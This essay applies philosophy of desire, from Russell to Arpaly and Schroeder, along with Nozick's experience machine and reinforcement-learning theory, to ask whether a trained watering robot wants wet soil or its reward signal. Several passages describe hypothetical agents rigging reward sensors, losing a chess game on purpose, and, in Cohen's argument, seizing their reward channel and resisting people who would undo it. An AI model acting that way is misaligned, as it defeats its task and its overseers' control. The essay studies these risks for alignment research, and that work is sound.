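Designers might prefer to have the agent learn its utility function. Dewey's "value learners" start with probabilities over several utility functions, update them from experience, and judge a possible future by the probabilities they would have in that future. *Value learners and wireheading* motivates this with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to its owner's home or workplace. Suppose the drone thinks the two addresses are equally likely to be right and can find out which one is for a small fee. If it judged futures by its current probabilities, delivering to either address would be worth 0.5, and it would have no reason to find out. If it instead judges them by the probabilities it would have after finding out, the expected value of checking first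 is almost 1.

An agent that judges outcomes by the utility function it will have learned may gain by tampering with the evidence it learns from. Everitt and Hutter describe a chess-playing agent that must infer its utility function from its rewards. It gives a probability of 2/3 to a function on which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to one on which losing is worth 1. It can either reach a neutral position, worth 0 on both functions, or lose. Losing without tampering has an expected value of −1/3. But if the agent loses and also fixes its reward sensor at 1, the only function that fits the evidence is the one that favours losing. The loss is worth 1 on that function, so the agent loses on purpose. Everitt and Hutter prove that an unconstrained learner of this kind always ranks acts by expected reward, as an ordinary reward maximizer does.

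Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to let the agent choose an act only if the probabilities it predicts for the rewards match those implied by its current beliefs about the utility functions. In the chess example, those beliefs imply a 1/3 chance that losing without tampering with the sensor produces a reward of 1. If the agent rigs the sensor, it predicts a reward of 1 for certain, so the rule excludes the act. They compare this with looking for milk in a fridge. Seeing milk should change your mind about whether there is any, but deciding to look shouldn't, and holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes would be cheating. The remedy requires the agent's two sets of probabilities to agree whenever the sensor hasn't been tampered with. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to ensure this reliably, and their proof covers only a single act followed by a single reward.

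### Would people enter an experience machine?

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted. In his 1989 version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, people enter for life and forget that they entered. This matches the robot's plan to spoof its senses and forge its memory. A belief-targeting agent would enter if it expected the machine to give it the right beliefs. Everitt and Hutter note that a reward maximizer would also enter, but their utility agent would not.

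Nozick's experience machine offers pleasure together with false beliefs, so a decision to enter wouldn't show which of the two someone wanted. Tomasik changes the machine so that it would make people believe that they, their families and the world were perfectly happy. He thinks people would refuse to enter because, by their present values, they would be abandoning their families, even though they would have no complaint once inside.

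Most people say they would refuse Nozick's offer, but they might be attached to reality or just to the life they already have. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tried to separate these two explanations by reversing the choice. Participants imagined learning that their lives so far had taken place in a machine, and chose whether to stay or go back to reality. The Chronicle of Higher Education gives the results for three versions, each with a different real life. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers had participants choose for a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine and had most of his enjoyable experiences there. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, asked about two equally pleasant lives for a stranger, and Hindriks and Douven (2018) tested a short version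 of Nozick's offer.

| Choice | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine? (Weijers) | 84% |
| Enter the machine, short version? (Hindriks and Douven) | 71% |
| Leave the machine for an unknown real life? (De Brigard) | 54% |
| Leave it for life as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco? (De Brigard) | 50% |
| Leave it for a maximum-security prison? (De Brigard) | 13% |
| Which life for a stranger with a divided past? (Weijers) | about 45% |
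| Which of two equally pleasant lives for a stranger? (Rowland) | over 90% |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites only one figure from De Brigard's experiment, the 13 percent who chose to leave the machine for a life in prison. That figure is the least informative of the three, since someone can value reality highly and still not want to go to prison for it. The version that doesn't describe the real life is a better test. About half chose to leave, whereas hardly anyone would have if people cared only about keeping what they had. If they cared only about reality, the share who chose to leave should have matched the share who refused to enter the machine in other studies, but it seems to have been lower. This comparison is rough, because the studies used different participants and wording, and De Brigard's samples were small.

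Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, argues that status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are, best explains why people refuse the machine. His experiments suggest that it is only part of the explanation. Support for the machine rose by about 40 percentage points between Nozick's original scenario and the one about a stranger with a divided past. Removing distracting details accounted for 16 of these points, choosing for a stranger for 12, and dividing the stranger's past for another 12. Choosing for someone else may also weaken status quo bias, so the bias might explain 12 to 24 points. In the final scenario, 54.5 percent of 82 participants chose the machine, which is too close to an even split to show that most people would prefer it. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, suggests risk aversion as another possible reason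 for refusing.

Rowland's figure has a different weakness. Participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good, and even a slight preference for reality would be enough to decide between lives that were otherwise the same. So the figure suggests that many people give reality some weight, but it doesn't show how much pleasure they would give up for it. Hindriks and Douven's other results are relevant to that question, because only 29 percent of participants would enter the machine, but 53 percent would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences without replacing the world around them. A pill is also more familiar than a machine, which may explain some of the difference.

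Some people refused the machine for moral reasons. One of Weijers's participants mentioned "responsibilities to others", and a philosopher in a study by Löhr said, "I cannot ignore my husband and son." The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such answers as failures to follow the instructions, because Nozick asked what is good for the person choosing. They are more relevant to whether people care only about their own beliefs. The philosopher refused because the husband and son would be neglected, and they would be just as neglected if the machine made the philosopher believe they were fine.

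A hedonist can still say that people refuse because the thought of entering upsets them now, and that may be true of some of them. But Butler would ask why the thought of deserting a family should upset someone who cared only about their own state of mind.

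## What makes a learned desire about the task or about the signal

In Hibbard's and Everitt's designs, a person decides in advance which part of the world the utility function should score. A robot that learns by reinforcement has no such function. Suppose its owner trains it for a month with an accurate sensor, until it fills its can and waters the soil every day. If it now wants something, it might want the wet soil, the "wet" reading or the score. All three occurred together on every successful day, so we can't tell which it wants from the training record alone.

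Nobody wrote down the desires of animals and people either, and philosophers have long argued about what makes those desires about one thing rather than another. Their theories lead to different conclusions about whether the robot's desire is about the task or the signal.

### Whatever ends the behaviour

In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), Bertrand Russell tried to define desire by what an animal does. A hungry animal is restless until it finds food, and then it rests. He called this a "behaviour-cycle", a series of movements that tends to cause a certain result and continues until it does, unless death, an accident or another cycle interrupts it. The purpose of the cycle is the result that ends it, and the animal desires that purpose while the cycle lasts (quoted in Griffin, 2015, *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*). Russell wanted to explain people in terms fairly similar to those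 he used for animals. Psychoanalysis had also convinced him that people are often wrong about their own motives, so he thought they had to discover those motives by observing their own behaviour.

Suppose the robot pours until the score turns to 1 and then returns to its dock. If the sensor jams at "wet", the robot stops even though the soil is dry. If the sensor stops working, the robot keeps pouring after the soil is soaked. The score ends the behaviour whether or not the soil is wet, so on Russell's theory the robot desires the score.

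Ludwig Wittgenstein objected that, on this view, if he wanted an apple and a punch in the stomach took away his appetite, he would really have wanted the punch. Likewise, the robot would have wanted a flat battery, since that also ends the watering.

Russell could answer that the punch is an accident that interrupts the cycle. He defined an accident as the intervention of purely physical laws, as when an animal falls off a cliff. Griffin replies that physical laws govern everything an animal does. A bottle that slips from someone's hand falls just as it would if they had let go on purpose. To call the fall an accident, an observer must already know that the person wanted a drink. The same problem arises when another cycle interrupts the first. Someone who goes to the fruit bowl for a banana, finds none and eats an apple behaves exactly like someone who wanted an apple.

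Russell could also say that the purpose is whatever such behaviour *tends* to bring about, since looking for apples seldom ends in a punch. But this assumes that we can already tell which behaviour counts as looking for apples. It also gives the wrong answer for agents that usually fail. On this account, a police force that rarely catches anyone would desire that criminals escape, to use Griffin's example, and a robot with a badly leaking watering can would want dry soil.

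### Fulfilment and satisfaction

In *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback*, Baumann tries to reconcile Russell with Wittgenstein by separating three things that can happen to a desire. If Annie wants a ham sandwich, getting one fulfils her desire, even if she is still hungry afterwards. A cheese sandwich might satisfy her without fulfilling the desire. If she gives up on lunch, the desire may cease.

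With this distinction, Russell can exclude the punch by requiring that the behaviour end in pleasure or relief, and that the relief come from the behaviour that the original discomfort set off. These requirements also exclude a falling branch that happens to scratch an itchy elbow.

But the repaired theory still describes only satisfaction. Wittgenstein pointed out that people can say they wished for an apple but a pear satisfied them. We learn what will satisfy a wish only from experience, whereas the wish itself determines what would fulfil it. Baumann accepts this and adds that satisfaction can't distinguish some desires, since wanting one candidate to win and wanting the other to lose may end in the same pleasure.

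Baumann's reconciliation concerns what people believe about their own desires. "I want to eat an apple but that won't satisfy me!" sounds paradoxical if it means the apple won't be satisfying in any way. A rational person who believes they want something also believes that getting it would be satisfying to some degree. An addict who wants to stop may still want the drug while believing that taking it will be unsatisfying overall, but Baumann counts this as irrational.

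Wet soil could fulfil the robot's desire, and the score could satisfy it. Baumann's link between fulfilment and satisfaction would then require the robot to have beliefs about its own desires, which a robot trained to water plants may lack. Baumann also allows satisfaction to be part of what someone wants, as when Annie wants a sandwich *as* something that will end her hunger. Similarly, the robot might want wet soil as something that scores 1. His account allows either this desire or a desire simply for wet soil, and doesn't explain how training would produce one or the other.

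### Whatever reinforces the behaviour

Jamie Whyte's theory of 1991 keeps Russell's idea that a desire's object makes the desire go away, and adds a condition about learning. Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, states it for what Whyte calls "basic" desires. A desire is for some result if three things hold:

1. The desire causes an act, and the act causes the result.
2. The result makes the desire go away.
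3. The desire's going away makes the same desire more likely to cause the same act in future.

Someone who wants chocolate goes to the fridge, eats some, stops wanting it, and is more likely to try the fridge next time. Getting punched also removes an appetite, but it doesn't teach anyone to seek out punches.

Whyte saw that this was not enough. Suppose Prema wants genuine cherries because she thinks they are healthier, but can't distinguish them from imitations. The imitations remove her desire and reinforce what she did to get them. Whyte therefore asked what would satisfy and reinforce the desire under "normal" conditions. He required that the result would still satisfy and reinforce the desire however much her perception improved. Imitations fail this test because a better palate would detect them. He couldn't define normal conditions as those in which Prema gets what she wants, because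 that would be circular, or as the usual conditions, because mistakes can be common.

Anandi Hattiangadi objected that this is circular too, since what counts as an improvement depends on what Prema wants. One reply is to define improvement without mentioning desire, as becoming able to tell more states of the world apart. But some of those abilities, such as distinguishing subatomic particles, have nothing to do with cherries. Others might change the desire. For example, a finer palate could make her want only cherries of a particular acidity. Selecting the relevant abilities therefore still requires knowing what she wants.

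A different reply applies the theory only to inclinations for sensations, such as the taste of cherries. An imitation that produces the taste satisfies that inclination, so the theory has no mistake to explain. A desire for genuine cherries must then get its object in some other way.

The robot example shows the circularity, because choosing which instrument to improve already decides what the robot wants. Suppose its owner improves its camera until it can spot any cloth on the sensor. If the scoring program still uses only the sensor, a false reading will still score 1 and reinforce whatever produced it, so the desire is for the reading or the score. If the owner instead improves the sensor until nothing can fool it, only wet soil reinforces the behaviour, so the desire is for wet soil.

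Whyte had a second method for finding the content of desires that reinforcement can't explain, such as the desire to be cremated. Such a desire is for whatever its acts are guaranteed to bring about if the beliefs that help cause them are true. A belief's truth condition is whatever would guarantee that the acts it helps cause fulfil the desires that also cause them. Whyte hoped to start from basic desires, use them to find the content of beliefs, and use those beliefs to find the content of other desires. Chandler argues that this process can't get started. If a belief combines only with a basic desire, it can't be used to find the content of other desires. If it also combines with other desires, its content depends on theirs, which is still unknown.

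Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, discusses a further difficulty. Someone may have only true beliefs about where the cookies are and still fail to get them because the cupboard is locked. Whyte replied that people who act also believe that nothing will get in their way. Nanay answers that people often act when they think they have only a chance of succeeding. Defining the extra belief instead as whatever would guarantee success makes the theory true by definition, so it explains nothing.

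Even without these problems, the method would not distinguish the task from the signal. Chandler notes that true beliefs can guarantee much more than an agent cares about. If the robot correctly believes that tipping the can wets the soil and that wet soil scores 1, then tipping the can guarantees both wet soil and a score of 1.

### Whatever the reward system treats as a reward

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder (2014) locate desire in the part of the brain that learns from reward, a theory that Pober (2024) explains and then amends in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that to desire something for its own sake is to constitute it as a reward, and that a reward is whatever triggers a certain kind of learning. Warren Quinn's example of Radioman describes a man who turns on every radio he finds but gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. On their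 theory, he has a habit but no desire, unless his reward system responds to radios being on.

Schroeder describes a desire as a lasting arrangement in which representing some object would help to produce a reward-based learning signal. Someone whose brain responds this way to representations of cake desires cake. The theory does not imply that people desire the signal itself, because the representation determines what a desire is for, and the signal only explains why the state is a desire.

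The reward system computes both the reward it is receiving and the reward it expects, and the difference between them drives learning. Pober's amendment depends on this distinction. In one example, Marge expects to hate frog legs, tries them to be polite and loves them. In another, Homer's mouth waters at a chocolate bar he loved as a child, but he finds it far too sweet. On the original theory, Marge wanted frog legs all along and Homer didn't want the chocolate bar. Arpaly and Schroeder can explain this by saying that the two had other desires, perhaps for a certain taste, and false beliefs about what would provide it. Pober thinks it more natural to say that Homer wanted the bar and that Marge acquired a desire for frog legs when she ate them.

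Pober identifies a desire with a standing disposition to expect reward. In an experiment by Schultz and colleagues, monkeys received juice if they pressed the left of two levers when a light blinked. In early trials, their dopamine neurons became more active when the juice arrived. Later, the neurons became more active when the light blinked, and the expected juice produced no burst. Pober argues that a desire has to be active before its object arrives, since the desire moves the agent to go and get the object, and only the expectation of reward is active early enough.

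The two theories can differ on whether a robot still has a desire after training. Suppose the owner disconnects the scoring program. Nothing in the robot now treats wet soil as a reward, so on the original theory the robot no longer desires wet soil. On Pober's theory, it could still have a desire if training left it with estimates of how much reward to expect. A robot that learned only a policy, with no such estimates, would have no desires on either theory.

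The scoring program may also never have been part of the robot. Butlin points out in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* that in one common kind of training, a network processes its input before the reward changes its weights, so the reward doesn't affect how the network processed that input. Other systems receive past rewards as part of their input and can connect those rewards with what they did.

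Both reward theories also assume that we know what the agent's inner states represent. If the robot's reward system responds to an inner state that represents wet soil, the robot desires wet soil, but if that state represents only the sensor's reading, the robot desires a certain reading.

### The problem of distance

According to teleological theories, what a mental state represents depends on biological or learned functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that a thing's function is usually what natural selection, or a similar process such as learning, selected it for. A thing can have a function it fails to perform, as when a pineal gland can't secrete melatonin. Similarly, someone may mistake paper blowing down the street for a cat, and the theories try to explain why their mental state still represents a cat.

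But selection acts on a whole causal chain. A frog snaps at flies because a certain state in its visual system triggers its tongue. In its ancestors, a passing fly moved a small dark patch across the retina, and the patch caused that state. The problem of distance is to explain why the state represents the fly, the distant cause, rather than the patch, the nearer one.

Fred Dretske's answer depends on how many ways an animal can detect the same thing. If it can recognize food by sight and smell, and can learn new signs of it, no fixed list of sensory stimuli corresponds to its inner state. The state represents food because food is the only thing common to every way of detecting it. On this view, a robot with only a moisture sensor represents the sensor's reading. If a robot can also reach the same inner state through its camera or its memory of watering, and can learn further signs of wetness,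 that state represents wet soil.

For Ruth Millikan, what a state represents depends on how the rest of the animal uses it. The tongue's movement feeds the frog only if there is food in front of it, so the frog's state represents food rather than a patch on the retina. What the robot's state represents would then depend on what counts as successful use. If success is keeping the plants alive, the state would represent wet soil, which the plants need to survive, but if success is a high score, it would represent a "wet" reading, which is enough to get that score.

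Karen Neander argues from the order of explanation that the frog's state represents the fly. Selection favoured responding to the patch because this was how frogs responded to flies, and they did not respond to flies in order to respond to patches.

These answers work best for perception, where the causal chain runs from the world into the agent. A goal concerns the effects of an act. For the robot, that chain runs from the can to the soil, the reading and the score, and ends in a change to its policy. Training preserved the habit of wetting the soil because it raised the score, not the other way round. Neander's reasoning about flies and patches, applied to goals, therefore seems to favour the score over the soil.

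Evolution gives some reason to doubt that conclusion. Hunger persisted because eating helped animals reproduce, but a hungry frog wants a fly, not descendants. A goal can differ from the result that explains why it survived selection.

### Goals that come from training

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, applies to artificial systems the idea that history creates standards of success. He builds on Dretske, who holds that a bird's pecking at red pellets is an action if the bird learned to do it because one of its inner states correlates with the pellets. Butlin thinks this criterion is too broad, because AlexNet, a network trained to label photographs, also meets it. AlexNet learned to output "panda" because certain inner patterns correlate with pandas. But its outputs had no effect on which photograph came next, so it never learned to produce one output for the sake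 of a later result.

Reinforcement learning differs in this respect. One method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward to expect after taking act $a$ in situation $s$. After each act it moves the estimate in the direction of

$$R + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a),$$

where $R$ is the reward just received, $Q(s',a')$ is the estimate for the best act in the new situation, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later reward. Suppose the robot fills its can for no reward and then pours for a reward of 1. Both estimates start at 0, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and each update covers half the difference. After one round, pouring has an estimate of 0.5 and filling is still at 0. In the second round, filling rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, although it has never earned anything itself. The robot comes to fill the can because of what filling makes possible.

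Butlin proposes that a system is an agent if its behaviour was shaped by this kind of learning, which is sensitive to the later benefits of an output. The standard depends on how the system learned in the past, so a robot that learned this way remains an agent after its owner stops all further learning. A second robot that learned to copy the first from labelled examples would not be an agent, even if it behaved identically. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin adds that systems which search ahead with a model of their environment may also act for reasons.

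On this account, an output is correct if it contributes to maximizing reward, which suggests that the robot's standard of success is the reward signal. In one of Butlin's main examples, a network learned to play Atari games with the game score as its reward, so the task and the signal can't be separated. They diverge for the watering robot if its sensor jams at "wet", because pouring then earns no extra reward and staying in the dock is the correct output.

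Being subject to a standard of correctness is different from representing and wanting something. Butlin himself notes that a heart can succeed or fail at its function without being an agent. Similarly, a standard about scores may apply to the robot even if none of its states represents a score.

### Reward as evidence

de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, asks what in people corresponds to the reward in reinforcement learning. One answer is an inborn signal from things like food, sex and injury. That would make science and love mere means to such signals, as psychological hedonism does, and would make pressing a reward button the best possible life. Another answer is the achievement of a person's ultimate goals. But people acquire new goals, presumably by learning, and learning already needs a target.

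De Font-Reaulx thinks both answers are wrong to assume that the agent tries to maximize reward as well as learn from it. In his view, the agent only learns from the reward signal, which is evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", that the agent tries to maximize. Similarly, the light on a person's retina is evidence of how far away an object is, but their sense of distance is not about their retina.

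The formal model begins with an unknown parameter $\theta$ that fixes the basic value $u_\theta(s,a,s')$ of moving from situation $s$ to $s'$ by act $a$. The agent never observes the true parameter, $\theta^*$. After each step it receives a signal $o$, whose probability depends on what happened and on $\theta$. It then updates its credence $b$ in each possible $\theta$ by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}(\theta) \propto P(o_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, \theta)\, b_t(\theta).$$

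The agent estimates the value of a situation by averaging over the possibilities, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. The estimate converges on the true value if the agent's model is well specified and the evidence is not systematically misleading. In standard reinforcement learning, by contrast, the agent learns from the reward and also aims to maximize it.

Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that watering a certain cactus has basic value 1 or 0. An uncovered sensor gives a high signal with probability 0.9 if watering is valuable and 0.1 if it isn't, so one high signal raises the robot's credence that watering is valuable from 0.5 to 0.9. If the robot knows that a cloth on the sensor makes the signal high in either case, its credence stays at 0.5. De Font-Reaulx compares a manufactured signal to an optical illusion, which we can discount once we know its source. A rational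 agent of this kind has no reason to wirehead, because wireheading would only produce misleading evidence about what it wants.

The agent doesn't need Bayes' rule. It can feed the signal into an ordinary learning rule like the one above, though applied to situations, and if it keeps a separate estimate for each situation, those estimates still converge provided that

$$\mathbb{E}[o_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}] = u_{\theta^*}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

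The signal may be noisy, but it must be accurate on average about each step. De Font-Reaulx gives an example of an agent that fails this condition because its basic value is healthy eating but its signal responds to sugar.

If every cloth day produces a signal of 1, this simpler learner's estimate for cloth days rises towards 1, whatever their basic value. The claim that an evidentialist agent won't wirehead therefore depends on the agent's ability to recognize and discount a manufactured signal. De Font-Reaulx thinks people can revise their values by reflection in this way, as when someone wants a doughnut less after reading that it has 600 calories.

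The theory also leaves open what makes the robot's basic value about soil. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size, and says that it needn't correspond to anything in the world. He imagines Kurt, who optimizes for holiness even if nothing is holy. So the theory could be right that the robot's target isn't its signal without showing that the target is wet soil. During honest training, the signal was equally good evidence for a basic value that tracked the soil and for one that tracked the reading. The convergence result doesn't determine which of these the robot has, because it takes $\theta^*$ as given.

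### What a reward number means

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to the words of a language. A reward of 7 has no meaning by itself, because multiplying every utility by ten and adding three leaves an agent's preferences unchanged. They propose that rewards get their meaning from the preferences over policies that they express, so two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank policies in the same order.

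Rewards with different numbers can therefore express the same goal, though even a small change to the rewards can change the goal. An owner might give the robot an extra point each time the soil becomes wetter. The robot could then earn points forever by repeatedly drying the soil with a fan and watering it again. If the owner also subtracts a point each time the soil becomes drier, the robot gains nothing from this cycle, and the best way to care for the plants is the same as before the owner added these points.

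Some preferences can't be expressed by rewards that depend only on the latest step. Suppose the robot always visits the north pot and then the south pot, and its owner wants it to use the can on one and the hose on the other, in either order. Let $N$ and $S$ be the rewards at the two pots. Then

$$[N(\text{can}) + S(\text{hose})] + [N(\text{hose}) + S(\text{can})] = [N(\text{can}) + S(\text{can})] + [N(\text{hose}) + S(\text{hose})].$$

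The two acceptable plans together earn the same total reward as the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable plans can't each earn more reward than both unacceptable plans. The owner can solve this by making the reward at the south pot depend on which tool the robot used at the north pot.

This limits what computer scientists call the reward hypothesis. Richard Sutton proposed that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, call this one of the field's dogmas. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, prove exactly when it holds for rewards that depend only on the latest step. The preferences must satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility and a fifth about time. Under the fifth, adding the same event to the start of two histories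 may shrink the difference in value between them by a factor that depends only on the event, but may not reverse it. The owner of the two pots breaks this axiom, because using the can at the north pot reverses which tool is better at the south pot.

Bowling and colleagues also distinguish goals about what the agent observes from goals about what its designer observes. If the robot's preferences concern only its own observations and acts, it can't prefer a day when the soil got wet to an otherwise identical day when the sensor jammed at "wet" and the soil stayed dry. Its owner can tell the two days apart by feeling the soil, and so can prefer one to the other.

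On Abel and Ho's account, a reward for wet soil and a reward for a "wet" reading mean the same thing if every plan available to the robot makes wet soil and a "wet" reading equally likely, as in a kitchen where it can't tamper with the sensor. If the robot can reach a cloth and use it to tamper with the sensor, the two rewards rank its plans differently and no longer mean the same thing. What the robot wants then depends on how it would rank plans it never had a chance to try in training.

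### How the verdicts compare

The table gives each theory's verdict on the robot after a month of honest training.

| Theory | What the robot's desire is about | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Russell | The score | What ends the behaviour is what the robot wanted |
| Baumann | Whatever the desire specifies, perhaps the soil | The desire already has a content |
| Whyte | The reading or the score, unless the owner perfects the sensor | One can say which improvements in perception are relevant |
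| Arpaly and Schroeder | Whatever its reward system represents when it produces the signal | The scoring program is part of the robot |
| Pober | Whatever it has learned to expect reward from | Training left it with expectations as well as a policy |
| Dretske | The soil, if it can detect and learn to detect wetness by many routes | An account of perception also applies to goals |
| Butlin | The score, as a standard of success | A standard set by training is enough for a goal |
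| de Font-Reaulx | Basic value, which may or may not track the soil | Something other than the signal fixes basic value |
| Abel and Ho | Undecided between soil and reading until plans exist that separate them | A goal is no more than a ranking of policies |

Theories that look only at what stopped or strengthened the behaviour support the view that the desire is about the signal, because in a trained robot the signal does both. The desire can count as being about the soil only on a theory that also includes how the robot represents its situation, and two robots with the same training scores may differ in this. One may have learned to expect reward whenever the sensor reads "wet", while the other expects it only when the camera and its memory agree.

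An owner could compare the robots by putting a cloth on the sensor while each one watches. If a robot still expects reward from watering but none from the false reading, that is evidence that its desire is not about the reading. It is not evidence that the desire is about the soil, because a robot that wants only to believe the soil is wet would also expect no reward from the false reading if it remembered the cloth.

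## Whether training on reward produces an agent that seeks reward

A test with a cloth on the sensor can reveal that a robot wants a high score rather than wet soil, but a month of training without sensor tampering includes no such test. The robot's behavior during that month is equally consistent with wanting wet soil, a high score, or a rough proxy for the task, such as an empty watering can.

### Why more honest training doesn't help

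Let $D$ be the record of what the robot did. Bayes' rule gives the owner's odds between the two aims after seeing it:

$$\frac{P(\text{task}\mid D)}{P(\text{score}\mid D)} = \frac{P(D\mid \text{task})}{P(D\mid \text{score})}\times\frac{P(\text{task})}{P(\text{score})}.$$

Suppose the owner starts out thinking that the robot is three times as likely to aim at the task as at the score. The robot would water the plants on 99 out of 100 honest days with either aim. The probability that it waters them on thirty honest days in a row is therefore about 0.74 under both hypotheses. The first fraction, which is the ratio of these probabilities, is 1, so the odds stay at 3 to 1, as they would after a thousand such days.

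Now the owner leaves a wet cloth within reach for one day, and the robot knows what the cloth would do to the sensor. Suppose a robot that aims at the task would use the cloth with probability 0.01, and one that aims at the score would use it with probability 0.9. If the robot uses the cloth, the odds that it aims at the task become 3 × 0.01/0.9, or 1 to 30. If it waters the plants instead, they become 3 × 0.99/0.1, or about 30 to 1. Either result gives the owner more evidence about the robot's aim than a thousand days without the cloth.

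A robot would also ignore the cloth if it wanted an empty can, or if it wanted to believe the soil is wet and expected to remember the cloth. To test whether it wants an empty can, the owner could leave out plants whose soil is already wet and see whether the robot pours anyway.

If the owner leaves the training procedure running on the day with the cloth, training makes the robot more likely to use the cloth again, because using it earns a score of 1. The score is the reward, so when completing the task and getting a high score require different actions, training rewards the action that scores higher. Uncorrected training can therefore treat the two aims alike or favour the score, but it can't favour the task.

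### The box and the camera

An agent that tries to work out what its reward depends on faces the same asymmetry. Cohen and colleagues use this asymmetry to argue that an advanced agent would take over sending its own reward. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is, and is always right. A camera films the display, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward.

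Two hypotheses fit all the rewards the agent has received so far. The distal hypothesis is that the reward is the number on the box, and the proximal hypothesis is that it is the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a sheet of paper marked "1" in front of the camera while the box shows 0.4. The distal hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.4 and the proximal one predicts 1. The agent receives 1, so it abandons the distal hypothesis. If it plans to maximize its reward over a long future, it now has a reason to keep the paper in place and to stop anyone from removing it.

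The argument has six assumptions:

| Assumption | What it does in the argument |
|---|---|
| An advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the origin of its reward, at least as well as a person | The agent thinks of the camera as well as the box |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | It will give up some reward to learn which hypothesis is true |
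| It has no large initial bias against the proximal hypothesis | It doesn't dismiss that hypothesis untested |
| Testing costs little | The test is worth doing |
| An agent with enough possible acts can probably achieve anything that theory doesn't rule out | It can find a way to control its reward |
| A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any contest it is possible to win | People can't stop it |

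Whether the agent should test its hypotheses depends on the second, third and fourth assumptions together. Suppose the agent gives the proximal hypothesis a probability of 0.01, and the paper would raise its reward from 0.9 to 1 at every later step if that hypothesis were true. If the agent must give up one unit of reward to run the test, the expected gain exceeds the loss once it expects more than 1,000 further steps, since 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1. Cohen contrasts this with an agent that shouldn't bother to test because it has five rewards left and thinks one hypothesis is a billion times likelier than the other. Because the expected gain depends on how many future steps the agent cares about, Cohen and colleagues consider myopia, or caring only about the near future, as a possible safeguard.

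Cohen expects the third assumption to fail for a program that has only ever seen chessboards. "Winning earns reward" is a much simpler hypothesis than one about a computer on Earth that simulates chess and stores the result. But an agent that already has to understand computers and cameras for its work can add the proximal hypothesis with little added complexity.

Developers could try to teach the agent the difference by covering the camera during training and pressing a button to mark those rewards as mistakes. Cohen replies that the proximal hypothesis would then become "the number the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which again fits everything the agent has observed. But each such correction makes the hypothesis more complicated, and Cohen leaves open whether enough of them could make the agent disregard it.

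The paper test is convincing for an agent that chooses actions by the reward it expects from them. Cohen, like the textbooks, treats choosing this way as part of what reinforcement learning is, but the argument doesn't show that training a network on reward would produce such an agent.

### Reward as a cause of habits

Turner denies that it generally would. *Reward is not the optimization target* treats reward as something that changes a policy, and holds that it need not become what the policy aims at. A simple training method called REINFORCE shows the difference. After each act it changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ by

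$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy picks act $a$ in situation $s$, $R$ is the reward that followed, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step.

Suppose the robot either waters the plants or stays in its dock, each with probability 0.5, and one parameter sets the log-odds of watering. It waters and scores 1. With $\alpha = 1$, the log-odds rise from 0 to 0.5, and the probability of watering rises to 0.62. The score determined the size of the change, but the robot didn't need a concept of a score. Whatever led it to pick up the can, such as a circuit that recognizes dry soil, now has more influence on what it does.

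Turner gives the example of someone who eats pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to eating the pizza, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". The reward strengthens thoughts about reward itself only if the person was already having them. Someone who went because the pizza would be rewarding might gradually come to care about reward for its own sake, but Turner sees this as only one of several ways that values can develop.

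Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. In the robot example, the test is whether the robot reliably prefers dry soil and a score of 1 to wet soil with the scoring program unplugged. An agent can meet Turner's definition without representing reward at all, so a reward optimizer in this sense is not always a reward-seeker. The test also doesn't distinguish a robot that values wet soil from one that values believing the soil is wet, because a robot that waters with the scoring program unplugged will still believe that the soil is wet.

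Turner answers several arguments for expecting training to produce agents that seek reward. One is that some learning algorithms provably arrive at a policy that maximizes reward, but the proofs require the agent to explore far more than a real one could. A robot that never touches the cloth, for example, is never rewarded for using it. Turner remarks that if the theorems applied to people, anyone could end up crossing the world for a drug they had never tried.

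Another argument is that training selects for reward and so should produce agents that pursue it. Turner objects that evolution selected for reproductive success without making people pursue it. Training that selects for reward also selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies reward. If the goal of a maze is the only red object in it, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for getting reward. This removes a reason to expect agents that pursue reward, but it isn't evidence against them, because an agent that pursued reward would do as well in the maze as one that pursued red objects.

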